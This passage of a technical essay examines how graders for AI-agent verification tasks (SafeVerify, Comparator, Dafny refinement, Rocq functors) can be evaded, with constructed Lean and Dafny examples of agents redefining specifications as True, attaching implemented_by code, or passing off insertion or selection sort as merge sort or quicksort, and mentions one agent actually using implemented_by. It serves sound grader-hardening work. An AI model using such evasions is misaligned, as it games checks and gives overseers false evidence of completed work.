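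It also requires every definition that is complete in the target to have the same body in the submission. If a definition depends on `sorry`, the agent may change its body, since the task is to fill in stubs.

This rule can let an agent bypass a required decomposition. Suppose the task author wants to keep the top level of merge sort unchanged, and writes `mergeSort` out in full, leaving only `merge` as a stub. Because `mergeSort` calls `merge`, it also depends on `sorry`, so SafeVerify lets the agent replace its body. The agent could then turn `mergeSort` into an insertion sort. SafeVerify's documentation warns about this case.

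The same rule can unfreeze a specification. An author might wrap a helper's contract in a definition:

```lean
def MergeSpec : Prop :=
  ∀ xs ys, Sorted xs → Sorted ys → Sorted (merge xs ys)

theorem merge_ok : MergeSpec := sorry
```

`MergeSpec` mentions the stub `merge`, so the agent may redefine `MergeSpec` as `True` and prove `merge_ok` immediately. The documentation's suggested fix for functions works here too. The definition should take the function as an argument:

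```lean
def MergeSpec (f : List Nat → List Nat → List Nat) : Prop :=
  ∀ xs ys, Sorted xs → Sorted ys → Sorted (f xs ys)

theorem merge_ok : MergeSpec merge := sorry
```

Now `MergeSpec` no longer depends on anything unfinished, and SafeVerify requires its body to match.

SafeVerify does not check for the keyword `implemented_by`, which an agent could use to attach separate executable code to a definition. An agent did this in Vero's shortest-path project. Such keywords are hard to detect in compiled files, so the documentation suggests searching the source text for them.

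### Comparator

Comparator is a newer tool from the Lean FRO, the organisation that develops Lean, and the reference manual calls it the gold standard. According to Reservoir's *Comparator* page, the author supplies a trusted challenge file and a short configuration. For the merge sort task, the configuration would be:

```json
{
  "challenge_module": "Challenge",
  "solution_module": "Solution",
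  "theorem_names": ["merge_sorted", "merge_perm", "mergeSort_correct"],
  "definition_names": ["merge", "mergeSort"],
  "permitted_axioms": ["propext", "Quot.sound", "Classical.choice"],
  "enable_nanoda": false
}
```

The two lists of names are in effect a required decomposition. Comparator checks that each listed theorem has the same statement in both files, uses only the permitted axioms and passes the kernel. (The last line turns off a second, independent kernel.) Comparator does not guarantee this for a lemma in the challenge file that isn't listed, so an author who forgets to list `merge_perm` has not required it.

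Comparator builds the submission in a sandbox, because Lean code can run arbitrary programs while it compiles and could otherwise tamper with the challenge file. It then exports the result and compares every declaration that the listed statements use. Henrik Böving, Comparator's developer, explained in the discussion with Rute that the comparison is syntactic and also covers the declarations that those depend on. A lemma with the same meaning but a different form therefore fails.

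In Comparator, the task author lists the definitions that may change under `definition_names`, whereas SafeVerify works them out from `sorry`. Comparator calls these definitions definition holes, and checks their names, types and axioms, but not what the functions do. Its developers warn in the documentation that agents can game many tasks with definition holes. In their example, a task asks whether a conjecture is true. The agent is supposed to fill in `True` or `False`, but it can fill in the conjecture itself and prove that it is equivalent to itself. The developers therefore say that a person or another program must always review such solutions. Every required helper function is a definition hole, so the warning applies to all of them.

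Comparator is fairly slow because it is built for high assurance. Böving measured about 20 seconds on one processor core for a recent proof, including a recheck of Lean's large mathematics library. Rute thought this acceptable for judging final results but probably too slow for many kinds of reinforcement learning, where a grader may have to check large batches of attempts. Rute also expected many challenge files to contain mistakes. Neither tool can detect these, since both treat the author's statements as correct.

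Syntactic comparison can be stricter than an author needs. Reservoir's *Lean 4 Gradescope Autograder*, a tool for marking students' homework, has an experimental alternative for definitions, which tries to prove that the student's definition equals the instructor's, using tactics the instructor chooses. In one of its test cases, it accepts a list reversal written with a fold, although the reference is recursive. This would be a reasonable way to compare two versions of `Sorted`, because equal predicates give a statement the same meaning. It could not enforce a choice of algorithm, because two functions are equal in Lean if they return the same result for every input, so a correct bubble sort on lists of numbers equals a correct merge sort.

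### Does the main proof use the helper?

SafeVerify and Comparator would both accept a submission that proves everything about `merge` but then sorts by insertion. Tan writes that a successful Dalek Bench solution must use the helpers to prove the main theorem, but the grader's listed checks cover only whether the file builds, what syntax it contains and which axioms it uses. An agent that proved the helpers, then proved the main theorem without using them, would apparently pass.

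A dependency graph can reveal an unused helper. Each declaration is a node, with an arrow to every other declaration it refers to. In Lean, a compiled proof refers to every lemma it uses, so a grader can follow the arrows from `mergeSort_correct` to see whether they reach `merge_sorted`. The `#print axioms` command searches for axioms this way, and Tan's metadata pass collected similar information for building the tasks.

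The grader should check the program separately from the proof, using a call graph to see whether `mergeSort` calls `merge`. An honest submission might call `merge` in the program but not use `merge_sorted` in the proof, because a Lean proof can unfold the definition of `merge` and reason about its code directly. This is impossible in Dafny if `Merge` is a method, because Dafny verifies callers using only the method's contract.

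An arrow in the graph shows only that one declaration mentions another. A program could call `merge`, discard the result and return something else. Dafny's proof dependencies provide a finer test. An announcement from Dafny (2023) defines them as the parts of a program that the verifier had to take into account to prove it correct, and describes features in version 4.4 that use them to report redundant assumptions and unspecified code.

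To prove a program correct, Dafny asks an SMT solver to look for a counterexample, and the proof succeeds when the solver shows that none exists. In *Static Coverage in Deductive Software Verification*, Tomb and Joshi (2025) label each assertion and assumption in the query, including each postcondition that a caller relies on. After a successful proof, the solver returns an unsatisfiable core, which is a set of labelled facts that were enough to rule out every counterexample. Anything outside the core is "uncovered", and the programmer could change it without breaking the proof.

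If a `Sort` method calls `Merge`, ignores the result and returns the output of an insertion sort, its proof doesn't need `Merge`'s postconditions, so they should be missing from the core. In a real merge sort they have to be present, because the proof of `Sort` has no other information about the merged sequence. The same test works for a required lemma such as `JoinSorted`.

But the core is only an approximation. Solvers don't usually return the smallest possible core, so an idle helper may occasionally appear in it. Tomb and Joshi have not seen this cause problems in practice, but their users were looking for mistakes in specifications, and an agent under pressure to pass a grader might find such cases more often. A required lemma that the agent called in good faith may also look unused, because a program can have several cores and the solver may be able to prove the step without the lemma.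 This matters less for a helper function like `Merge`, whose result the program needs.

### Language features that can carry the requirement

Some verification languages can enforce part of a required decomposition themselves. In Dafny, the author can put the task in an abstract module and have the agent write a second module that refines it:

```dafny
abstract module Task {
  predicate Sorted(s: seq<int>) {
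    forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |s| ==> s[i] <= s[j]
  }
  method Merge(a: seq<int>, b: seq<int>) returns (r: seq<int>)
    requires Sorted(a) && Sorted(b)
    ensures Sorted(r)
    ensures multiset(r) == multiset(a) + multiset(b)

  method Sort(s: seq<int>) returns (r: seq<int>)
    ensures Sorted(r)
    ensures multiset(r) == multiset(s)
}

module Submission refines Task {
  method Merge ... { /* the agent's code */ }
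  method Sort ... { /* the agent's code */ }
}
```

The three dots copy the signature from the author's module. Under the rules in Dafny's reference manual, the refining module may supply a missing body and add postconditions, but not preconditions. The body must still satisfy the original postconditions, and the types must stay the same. Lemmas follow the same rules as methods. `Sorted` already has a body, which refinement cannot replace, so the agent cannot change its definition either. The agent can still declare new functions and lemmas in its own module.

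Because an agent can add its own lemmas, the grader still has to look for unproved assumptions. An agent could mark a lemma `{:axiom}`, which tells Dafny to assume its contract, and use that lemma to prove anything. Refinement also doesn't require `Sort` to call `Merge`.

Abstract modules also let the author test the contracts before anyone writes the bodies. An example in Dafny's documentation declares a function `addSome` with no body, whose postcondition is that the result exceeds the input. A second module uses this postcondition to verify that `addSome(5)` is at least 6. An author can likewise write the top level of merge sort using a `Merge` with no body and check whether `Merge`'s contract is strong enough to verify the sort.

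A successful test can mislead if the contract contradicts itself. Tomb and Joshi describe a search function whose contract guarantees an index strictly between two given positions. When the positions are adjacent, no such index exists, and Dafny then proves a false assertion in the calling program. If this function were a required helper, the author's own program would verify, but the agent could not write a body that satisfies the contract. The coverage analysis can detect the problem because the false assertion does not appear in the core.

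F*, another verification language, keeps the fixed part of a module in a separate file. The *Interfaces* chapter of its tutorial describes interface files that declare functions and lemmas by name and type. A matching implementation file must define each one at that type. The interface can also contain full definitions, so an author would put `Sorted` there. The implementation file must define the functions and lemmas in the order the interface declares them, a quirk of the current checker that could cause an otherwise correct submission to fail.

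The tutorial's main example is an interface for 32-bit integers, with lemmas stating that converting to an ordinary number and back returns the original. The tutorial gives two implementations. One stores a natural number, and the lemmas take almost no work to prove. The other stores a vector of 32 bits, and the proofs take a page of tactics. Both satisfy the interface, so an agent with the same choice could take the easier one.

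The Rocq prover (formerly Coq) has module types, in which the task author lists the required functions and lemmas as parameters. When the agent closes its module, Rocq checks the contents against this list and reports an error if a field is missing or has the wrong type. Adding `with Definition` to the module type fixes the body of a particular definition.

Rocq also has functors, which are modules that take other modules as input. An author could write merge sort as a functor that accepts any module containing a `merge` function and its lemmas. The agent would supply only that module, and it could not leave `merge` unused, because the author's program calls it. In Lean, passing the stub as an argument, as SafeVerify's documentation suggests, has the same effect. The disadvantage is that the author has written the top level of the algorithm, so the agent has only the pieces left to verify.

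## Does requiring a partition routine or a merge step force the intended sort?

Requiring a helper does not by itself force the intended sort. An agent can write a correct merge and still submit insertion sort, or write a correct partition routine and still submit selection sort, which repeatedly takes the smallest remaining element. In some of these substitutes, the main program calls the required helper and the proof relies on it, so a dependency check passes. Further requirements rule out most of the substitutes, but they work better for merge sort than for quicksort.

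The evasions below are constructed examples. Existing benchmarks offer little evidence about which evasions agents would use. AlgoVeri (Zhao et al.), for instance, requires no helpers that an agent could work around.

### The two contracts

For quicksort, the author requires a routine that divides a list `xs` around a pivot `p`:

```dafny
method Partition(p: int, xs: seq<int>)
  returns (lo: seq<int>, hi: seq<int>)
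  ensures forall x :: x in lo ==> x <= p
  ensures forall x :: x in hi ==> x > p
  ensures multiset(lo) + multiset(hi) == multiset(xs)
```

For merge sort, the author uses the `Merge` contract from the earlier Dafny module:

```dafny
method Merge(a: seq<int>, b: seq<int>) returns (r: seq<int>)
  requires Sorted(a) && Sorted(b)
  ensures Sorted(r)
  ensures multiset(r) == multiset(a) + multiset(b)
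```

The last line of each contract has to compare how many times each element occurs. *Program Synthesis from Polymorphic Refinement Types* (Polikarpova, Kuraj and Solar-Lezama, 2015) gives an example sorting specification that compares only the sets of elements, so a routine that turned `[2, 2, 1]` into `[1, 2]` would satisfy it.

These contracts allow very little variation in the result. The integers in the input lists have only one sorted order, so every correct `Merge` returns the same list. `Partition` allows slightly more variation. The pivot determines which elements go into `lo` and which into `hi`, but the elements within each piece can be in any order.

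The author has these two main programs in mind. Both have the usual sorting contract, omitted here along with the proof hints:

```dafny
method MergeSort(s: seq<int>) returns (r: seq<int>)
{
  if |s| <= 1 { return s; }
  var m := |s| / 2;
  var a := MergeSort(s[..m]);
  var b := MergeSort(s[m..]);
  r := Merge(a, b);
}

method QuickSort(s: seq<int>) returns (r: seq<int>)
{
  if |s| <= 1 { return s; }
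  var k := 0;                // position of the pivot
  var lo, hi := Partition(s[k], s[..k] + s[k+1..]);
  var a := QuickSort(lo);
  var b := QuickSort(hi);
  r := a + [s[k]] + b;
}
```

### Unused and idle helpers

The simplest evasion is to verify `Merge` and then ignore it. A dependency check catches this, but it does not catch a call that achieves nothing:

```dafny
method MergeSort(s: seq<int>) returns (r: seq<int>)
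{
  var t := InsertionSort(s);
  r := Merge(t, []);
}
```

The list `t` is already sorted, and merging it with an empty list returns it unchanged. But `MergeSort` still calls `Merge`, and the proof depends on both of `Merge`'s postconditions, so they would appear in the unsatisfiable core.

Quicksort has a similar evasion:

```dafny
  var lo, hi := Partition(0, s);
  var a := InsertionSort(lo);
  var b := InsertionSort(hi);
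  r := a + b;
```

This sorts correctly whatever number the agent puts in place of 0, and the proof uses all three of `Partition`'s postconditions. If the input contains only positive numbers, `lo` is empty and insertion sort does all the sorting.

To exclude the idle merge, the author can add `requires |a| > 0 && |b| > 0` to its contract, and Dafny will reject the call `Merge(t, [])`. In Lean, a precondition is usually an assumption in a theorem about `merge`, which doesn't stop anyone from calling the function without meeting it. The author can instead make the condition an argument:

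```lean
def merge (xs ys : List Nat) (h : xs ≠ [] ∧ ys ≠ []) : List Nat := sorry
```

Every call then has to include a proof that neither list is empty. This is a little awkward for honest agents, because a recursive merge normally continues until one list is empty, so they would have to put the recursion in a separate function without that condition.

### Degenerate pieces

A list with one element is not empty, so the agent can still do this:

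```dafny
method MergeSort(s: seq<int>) returns (r: seq<int>)
{
  if |s| <= 1 { return s; }
  var rest := MergeSort(s[1..]);
  r := Merge(s[..1], rest);
}
```

Given `[4, 1, 3, 2]`, this program merges `[3]` with `[2]`, then `[1]` with `[2, 3]`, then `[4]` with `[1, 2, 3]`. Merging a single element into a sorted list inserts it in order, so the program is an insertion sort that uses `Merge` in place of `Insert`.

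Changing one line turns quicksort into selection sort. Instead of `var k := 0`, the agent writes `var k := MinIndex(s)`, where `MinIndex` finds the position of the smallest element. If the elements are all different, `lo` is always empty and `hi` contains everything except the pivot, so the program outputs the smallest element and sorts the rest.

Splitting off one element is the more tempting substitution because it spares the agent a few proof steps about the two halves, although the agent still has to verify all of `Merge`. Choosing the smallest pivot adds work because the agent also has to write and verify `MinIndex`. It can offset some of that work by not sorting `lo`, which contains only copies of the pivot.

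That shortcut can leave a required lemma unused. *Quicksort Revisited* (Certezeanu, Drossopoulou and colleagues) verifies a quicksort in Dafny with the help of four lemmas, one of which shows that the elements of the left piece remain smaller than the pivot after sorting. A selection sort that never sorts a left piece doesn't need this lemma, so a task author who required a similar one could detect that the proof didn't use it. But the agent could keep the pointless recursive call on `lo`, and the proof would need the lemma again.

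### Sorting as split and join

Computer scientists noticed these relationships in the 1970s, when they were trying to derive sorting programs systematically. Green and Barstow (1977), in *On Program Synthesis Knowledge*, wrote rules from which a computer could construct several sorts. Their general scheme splits the input in two, sorts the parts and joins the results. They classify four sorts by the sizes of the parts and by which step does most of the work:

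| | One element and the rest | Two parts of about equal size |
|---|---|---|
| The join does the work | Insertion sort | Merge sort |
| The split does the work | Selection sort | Quicksort |

Merge sort splits the list in the middle without looking at the elements, then compares them while merging. Quicksort compares the elements while partitioning, then joins the sorted pieces without further comparisons.

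Darlington (1978), in *A synthesis of several sorting algorithms*, derived six sorts by hand from one definition, which generates every permutation of the input and keeps the ordered one. Each derivation moves the test for order into the step that generates permutations, so the program never builds most of the unordered ones. To get quicksort, Darlington divides the input into a set of smaller elements and a set of larger ones. If the set of smaller elements always has exactly one element, the result is selection sort. The derivation of merge sort likewise produces insertion sort when one of the two parts is always a single element.

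Merritt's *An inverted taxonomy of sorting algorithms* (1985) treats insertion sort as an instance of merge sort and selection sort as an instance of quicksort. In the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's algorithm dictionary, Black's entry *easy split, hard merge* (2005) likewise lists merge sort with insertion sort, and Black's entry *hard split, easy merge* lists quicksort with selection sort.

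A required helper determines the row of Green and Barstow's table but not the column. An agent that must use `Merge` can submit either sort in the top row, and one that must use `Partition` can submit either sort in the bottom row.

Types can make the distinction more precise, but they do not force the intended sort. *Another iteration on “A synthesis of several sorting algorithms”* (Howard, 1994) represents the columns as two kinds of list, one made of an element followed by another list and the other built by appending two lists. The auxiliary function for merge sort then has to turn two sorted lists into one, much as the contract for `Merge` requires. But one of the appended lists can hold a single element and the other everything else, so these types also allow insertion sort.

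### What the piece sizes cost

Payr (2018), in *Formalization and Validation of Fundamental Sequence Algorithms*, attributes the efficiency of quicksort and merge sort to their underlying algorithms, partitioning and merging, so a task author might reasonably require them. Green and Barstow are more exact about merge sort, which they say is efficient because it joins ever-larger ordered sets.

The number of comparisons depends on the sizes of the lists being merged. Merging two lists of length *m* takes at most 2*m* − 1 comparisons, because each comparison places one element and the last element needs none. To sort eight elements, merge sort makes four merges of single elements (4 comparisons), two merges of pairs (at most 6) and one merge of two lists of four (at most 7), for a total of at most 17.

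If the program adds one element at a time, the merges can take 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 7 comparisons, for a total of 28. In general, merge sort takes at most *n* log₂ *n* − *n* + 1 comparisons when *n* is a power of two, and single-element merges take at most *n*(*n* − 1)/2.

| Elements | Merge sort with equal halves | Single-element merges |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 17 | 28 |
| 64 | 321 | 2,016 |
| 1,024 | 9,217 | 523,776 |

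Both columns use the same `Merge` code and proof. At 1,024 elements, the program with single-element merges can need almost 57 times as many comparisons as the other.

A worst-case bound on comparisons is less useful for recognising quicksort, because it cannot distinguish a quicksort that always uses the first element as its pivot from an ordinary selection sort. If the list is already sorted, the pivot is always the smallest remaining element, and this quicksort needs 523,776 comparisons to sort 1,024 elements, as many as selection sort. On randomly ordered elements, it needs only about 11,300 on average, while selection sort still needs 523,776.

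### Bounding the pieces

A verifier already places a weak limit on how the list is split, since each recursive call must receive a shorter list for the recursion to end. This rules out some real mistakes, such as a textbook quicksort printed in *Quicksort Revisited* that leaves the pivot in the range it partitions. If the pivot is the smallest element, the left piece is empty and the right piece is the whole range, so the program calls itself on the same range forever. The version that Certezeanu and colleagues verified sets the pivot aside before partitioning.

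Darlington's quicksort has the same gap when the first element is the smallest. But a piece one element shorter is enough for termination, so the verifier accepts insertion sort and selection sort. Howard mentions that a later paper corrected two errors in Darlington's derivation, but he doesn't describe them.

For merge sort, the author can demand nearly equal pieces in the contract:

```dafny
  requires |a| <= |b| + 1 && |b| <= |a| + 1
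```

Now the agent can't merge a single element with a list of more than two. It can, however, cut the input in half, sort both halves by insertion and merge them once:

```dafny
  var a := InsertionSort(s[..m]);
  var b := InsertionSort(s[m..]);
  r := Merge(a, b);
```

For 1,024 elements this takes up to 262,655 comparisons, about half as many as insertion sort and 28 times as many as merge sort.

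Banning this structure altogether would be a mistake. Green and Barstow point out that their conditions for a correct sort allow a different algorithm to sort the parts, and they recommend a quicksort that switches to insertion sort once the pieces are small. Whether such a program counts as a substitute depends on where it switches. Switching at 16 elements is good engineering, but a program that switches at half the input keeps very little of the requested algorithm. A condition on `Merge` alone cannot separate these cases, because it applies to each merge and not to how the program sorted the lists beforehand. It can also reject genuine merge sorts that sometimes merge lists of unequal length.

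### Fixing the pivot

A task author can bound the sizes of the pieces in merge sort because it splits by position, so the program controls them. The author can't bound the pieces in quicksort this way, because it splits by value and can produce very uneven pieces even when the agent has implemented it faithfully.

The task author can prescribe a rule for choosing the pivot. Certezeanu and colleagues describe one partition routine that picks its own pivot and another that receives it from the caller. In the first, a postcondition such as `p == s[0]` can enforce the rule. In the second, which is the form used in the contract above, the task author has to prescribe the line in the main program that chooses the pivot.

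Even then, the agent can bring back selection sort through `Partition`. Suppose the main program must always use the first element as the pivot. The contract for `Partition` does not specify the order within `lo` and `hi`, so the agent can write a version that moves the smallest element of each piece to the front. The next call uses that element as its pivot, so after the first partition the program removes one element at a time, as selection sort does.

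The author can prevent this by also requiring `lo` to list the elements up to `p` in the order they appear in `xs`, and `hi` to do the same for the others. This completely determines the result of `Partition`. The requirement suits a quicksort on lists, but many array versions would fail it because they swap elements from opposite ends.

Merge sort has no equivalent loophole. Because every correct `Merge` returns the same list, the agent cannot use its output to influence later splits.

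### When supplied helpers do choose the algorithm

In program synthesis, where a system searches for a program that meets a specification, the choice of helper functions can determine which sorting algorithm it finds. Polikarpova and colleagues' synthesizer, Synquid, takes as its specification a type with logical conditions attached, such as "an increasing list with the same elements as the input". For complex algorithms, the user also supplies the helpers' signatures. A helper that inserts into a sorted list leads to insertion sort, helpers that split and merge lead to merge sort, and helpers that partition and concatenate lead to quicksort.

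Synquid generated five sorting algorithms. It found insertion sort in 0.06 seconds when it had a routine for inserting an element, and merge sort in 2.1 seconds.

Polikarpova and colleagues also ran Synquid with `foldr` as the only supplied component. This function works through a list from right to left and combines each element with the result so far. Synquid inferred from the type of `sort` that the combining step had to add an element to a sorted list and return a sorted list. It then generated an insertion routine for that step, so the finished program was an insertion sort. In this case the supplied component steered the search even though it is not specific to sorting.

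This works because Synquid builds programs from a limited set of components. An agent in a verified algorithm task can usually write any function, including a complete `InsertionSort` next to the required `Merge`. The task's author could imitate Synquid by allowing new lemmas but no new functions, which would prevent the agent from adding a separate sort and leaving `Merge` idle. It would not exclude single-element merges, which need only `Merge`, a recursive call and a way to take the first element off a list.

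The author could also supply a function that splits a list into equal halves and remove the agent's other ways of taking lists apart. By then the author has made most of the decisions in the main program, so writing that program out would be simpler.

### Fixing the main program

If the author supplies `MergeSort` in full and leaves only `Merge` as a stub, the agent can't ignore the helper, call it without using its result or choose degenerate pieces, because the author's code determines what to merge. Howard's construction has this form, with a general function that contains the recursion and takes an auxiliary function as its argument. Passing it `merge` produces merge sort.

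Freezing the main program is straightforward in Lean, where proofs can be separate from the code, as long as the grader prevents the agent from changing it. In Dafny, the proof hints are often inside the method, so an agent that cannot edit the body of `MergeSort` cannot add an `assert` to it. The task author can include enough hints for the proof to succeed, or the grader can ignore lines that have no effect at run time when it compares the submission with the original.

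For quicksort, fixing the main program also fixes the pivot rule, but the agent can still rearrange the pieces inside `Partition` unless the contract specifies their order.

The agent may still have to prove that the main program sorts correctly, but it no longer has to work out how to divide the input or where to recurse.

### A helper that does all the work

A fixed main program still lets the agent choose the code inside the helper. In Lean, for example, the agent could write this:

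```lean
def merge (xs ys : List Nat) : List Nat :=
  insertionSort (xs ++ ys)
```

This `merge` joins the two lists and sorts the result from scratch with `insertionSort`. Once the agent has proved `insertionSort` correct, the required theorems `merge_sorted` and `merge_perm` follow almost immediately. This is the most attractive of the four evasions because the agent never has to verify a real merge. If the agent can also write the main program, it can define `mergeSort xs` as `merge xs []`. Dafny would reject that definition because `Merge` requires sorted inputs, but it would accept the same helper inside the author's `MergeSort`.

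The resulting program is slower than the insertion sort it contains because it keeps sorting lists that it has already partly sorted. With the simple list version of insertion sort, a fixed `MergeSort` can need 38 comparisons for 8 elements and 531,970 for 1,024, while insertion sort alone needs at most 28 and 523,776.

`Partition` can similarly sort `xs` and then cut it where the values start to exceed `p`. If the pivot is the first element, this gives quicksort its worst case, because the sorted pieces always have their smallest element at the front.

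Darlington considered this kind of join while deriving an algorithm for permutations. Given one permutation of each part, a program could discard both arrangements and compute all the permutations again. To avoid this, Darlington defined `Merge` to produce only permutations that keep the elements of each part in their existing order. This requirement rules out many permutations, but adding it to the sorting contract would have no effect, because the sorted output keeps the order of sorted inputs however the program computed it.

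No stronger statement about the returned list can help, since the real merge and the disguised insertion sort return identical lists. The author has to constrain the work done inside the helper. One way is to hide the type of the elements, so that the agent can compare two of them only by calling a routine that the author wrote. That routine adds one to a counter each time, and the contract for `Merge` limits the increase:

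```dafny
  ensures comparisons <= old(comparisons) + |a| + |b|
```

Here `old(comparisons)` is the value of `comparisons` before the call. A real merge of two lists of 512 elements needs at most 1,023 comparisons, which is within the limit of 1,024. Joining the lists and sorting them by insertion can take 263,166 comparisons, so the agent could not prove the postcondition.

A limit of `|xs|` comparisons on `Partition` would likewise rule out sorting the list first. It would also stop the agent from moving the smallest element of each piece to the front, because comparing every element with the pivot already reaches the limit.

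These limits would also reject some slow but recognisable merges. Green and Barstow count inserting the elements of one list into the other as one way to merge. A program that does this can exceed the limit if it searches from the start of the list for each element, even though it never sorts from scratch. Honest agents would also have more to prove, because the loop invariants in `Merge` and `Partition` would have to track the counter.

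## Can a required lemma about the whole program rule out a substitute?

A task author could add a lemma about the sort itself instead of constraining the helpers further. For merge sort, the obvious candidate is the recursion equation, in which sorting a list gives the same result as sorting its two halves and merging them. But every correct sort on integers satisfies this equation, including insertion sort, which never cuts a list in half.

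### Any two correct sorts are equal

A list of integers has exactly one sorted permutation. Take two sorted lists that contain the same elements the same number of times. Each starts with its smallest element, so the first elements agree. Remove them, and the same argument applies to what is left, until both lists are empty. If `sorted_perm_unique` is a Lean proof of this fact, the rest is short:

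```lean
theorem sorts_agree (f g : List Nat → List Nat)
    (hf : ∀ xs, Sorted (f xs) ∧ (f xs).Perm xs)
    (hg : ∀ xs, Sorted (g xs) ∧ (g xs).Perm xs) : f = g := by
  funext xs
  exact sorted_perm_unique (hf xs).1 (hg xs).1
    ((hf xs).2.trans (hg xs).2.symm)
```

Here `f` and `g` are any two functions that meet the sorting specification. For each input, both outputs are sorted permutations of it, so they are sorted permutations of each other and therefore the same list. The `funext` step turns agreement on every input into equality of the functions. Mathlib, Lean's mathematics library, contains this result for merge sort and insertion sort as the theorem `mergeSort_eq_insertionSort`, listed in LeanSearch's *Mathlib.Data.List.Sort*, a searchable copy of the documentation. The proof only combines the facts that each sort permutes its input and returns a sorted list.

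In Lean, equal functions share every property that a theorem can state about them, so a required lemma that is true of the reference merge sort is also true of any correct substitute. A lemma can't distinguish them by running time, because Lean's logic can't express how long an ordinary function takes to run.

Programmers make good use of this. According to Lean's *Init.Data.List.Sort.Basic*, the library's `mergeSort` is a simple version meant for proofs, and compiled programs run a faster one that the library proves equivalent. Similarly, *Verifying Asymptotic Time Complexity of Imperative Programs in Isabelle* (2018) states the correctness of a merge sort as equality with the library function `sort`. It then replaces the merge sort with `sort` in the theorem that other proofs will use, so that part of the theorem no longer identifies the algorithm.

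### Merge sort's equation holds for insertion sort

Suppose the author requires this lemma:

```lean
theorem sort_split (xs : List Nat) :
    mergeSort xs =
      merge (mergeSort (xs.take (xs.length / 2)))
            (mergeSort (xs.drop (xs.length / 2))) := sorry
```

The agent writes an insertion sort and names it `mergeSort`. On `[4, 1, 3, 2]`, the left side of the equation is `[1, 2, 3, 4]`. On the right, insertion sort turns the halves into `[1, 4]` and `[2, 3]`, and merging them gives `[1, 2, 3, 4]` again.

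The general proof has three steps:

1. Both sorted halves are in order, so by `merge_sorted` the right side is in order.
2. By `merge_perm`, the right side has the same elements as the two sorted halves together, and so the same elements as `xs`.
3. The left side is also a sorted permutation of `xs`, so by uniqueness the two sides are equal.

The agent has to prove both merge lemmas anyway, so the new requirement adds only a few lines to the proof. The requirement can also make a check on the proof less reliable. The agent can prove `mergeSort_correct` by rewriting with `sort_split` and then citing `merge_sorted`. The proof's dependency graph then includes the required lemma even though the program never calls `merge`, so detecting the substitution requires a call graph of the code.

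Quicksort's equation has the same weakness. Under it, sorting a list with first element `p` gives the remaining elements up to `p` in sorted order, then `p`, then the larger elements in sorted order. A single insertion sort satisfies both this equation and merge sort's.

### When several outputs are correct

The argument works only if each input has only one correct output. If a program sorts exam records by mark, and Ann and Cal both have 12, either may come first. Two correct programs can then return different lists, and a lemma can be true of one program and false of the other.

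The usual example is stability, which means that records with equal keys keep their original order. A selection sort that swaps elements in an array is not stable, so a stability lemma would exclude it. Given Ann (12), Cal (12) and Bob (9), the sort swaps Bob with Ann and returns Bob, Cal, Ann, which reverses Ann and Cal.

A required stability lemma would not rule out insertion sort as a substitute for merge sort, because both are stable in their usual forms. LeanSearch's *Init.Data.List.Sort.Lemmas* has a theorem that if some elements of the input already appear in sorted order, they appear in the same order in the output of merge sort. Mathlib has the same theorem for insertion sort. Requiring stability also makes the correct output unique even when records tie, because a stable sort has to break each tie by original position and no two records share a position. All stable sorts are therefore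 equal as functions, so further lemmas about the whole program can't distinguish them.

Similarly, if a path-finding specification asks for any route between two points, a lemma that the route is as short as possible excludes a plain depth-first search, which returns the first route it finds. If there are several shortest routes, a lemma can also require a particular one. But an agent could still list every route and pick the right one, just as it could make an unstable sort stable by attaching each record's original position before sorting. So these lemmas can exclude programs that return a wrong output, but they can't exclude a different way of computing the right output.

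### When are two programs the same algorithm?

Ideally, the task author would require a lemma stating that the submission is the same algorithm as merge sort. That lemma needs a definition of "the same algorithm" that is stricter than producing the same results but looser than having identical code. Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008) argue in *When are two algorithms the same?* that no precise equivalence relation captures the idea.

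In one of their examples, Blass alphabetizes exam papers by dividing them into small stacks, sorting each stack by insertion, then merging the stacks in pairs until one is left. With 60 papers there are 16 stacks of three or four. If each stack held a single paper, the method would be merge sort, and if one stack held all the papers, it would be insertion sort. Changing the size of the stacks slightly hardly seems to produce a new algorithm, but enough small changes lead from one sort to the other. If being the same algorithm were an equivalence relation, and each method in this chain were the same as the next, merge sort and insertion sort would have to be the same algorithm.

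Blass and colleagues find a similar chain for quicksort. A common version uses the median of three elements as its pivot, and few people would call it a different algorithm if it used five. But if the sample grows to the whole array, finding the first pivot is practically as hard as sorting.

They also argue that the answer depends on the purpose. Euclid's algorithm for the greatest common divisor originally used repeated subtraction, and the usual modern version uses division. Someone running the program may care about the difference in speed, while a mathematician citing the algorithm in a proof may care only about the idea.

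*Execution traces and reduction sequences* (2023) defines an algorithm as a set of execution traces, which record the steps a program goes through. Such a definition can distinguish merge sort from insertion sort, but it may also count two merge sorts as different algorithms because they differ in some minor step.

Doubrovinski (2025), in *A metric on programs computing the same function*, defines a distance between programs based on turning one into the other through a series of automatic rewriters. Each rewriter must preserve the behaviour of every program it could receive. A series is scored by the length of the shortest description of its most complicated rewriter, and the distance is the lowest score among all such series. Doubrovinski proves that these distances have no upper limit, even among programs for a single function. For functions defined on infinitely many inputs, no procedure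 can approximate the distance, even with an oracle that decides whether any program halts, so a grader couldn't use it.

A task author has to settle for requirements that expose a particular feature of how the program works. There are three main ways to do this.

### Proof by unfolding

The first is to require that `sort_split`, or a version of it, follow from the program's text alone. In Lean, some equations need an argument, while others hold by definition, meaning that both sides become the same expression once Lean unfolds the definitions and computes. The proof `rfl` works only for the second kind. The body of an insertion sort doesn't call `merge`, so unfolding it would never produce the right side of the equation.

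A theorem's statement can't require a proof by `rfl`, because Lean accepts any valid proof. SafeVerify and Comparator check statements and axioms, so they would also accept a proof by uniqueness. To require `rfl`, the task author has to write that proof and have the grader compile it against the agent's program.

This test often fails for a genuine merge sort. The *Recursive Definitions* chapter of Lean's reference manual explains that unfolding is reliable for structural recursion, where a function calls itself on a direct part of its argument, such as the tail of a list. Merge sort normally uses well-founded recursion instead, because it needs a separate proof that its halves are shorter. Such a function still satisfies its defining equation, but not necessarily by definition. In the chapter's example, division by repeated subtraction, Lean rejects `rfl` as a proof that dividing by zero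 gives 0, although the function's first line specifies this result. Lean accepts a proof that uses a general theorem about well-founded recursion.

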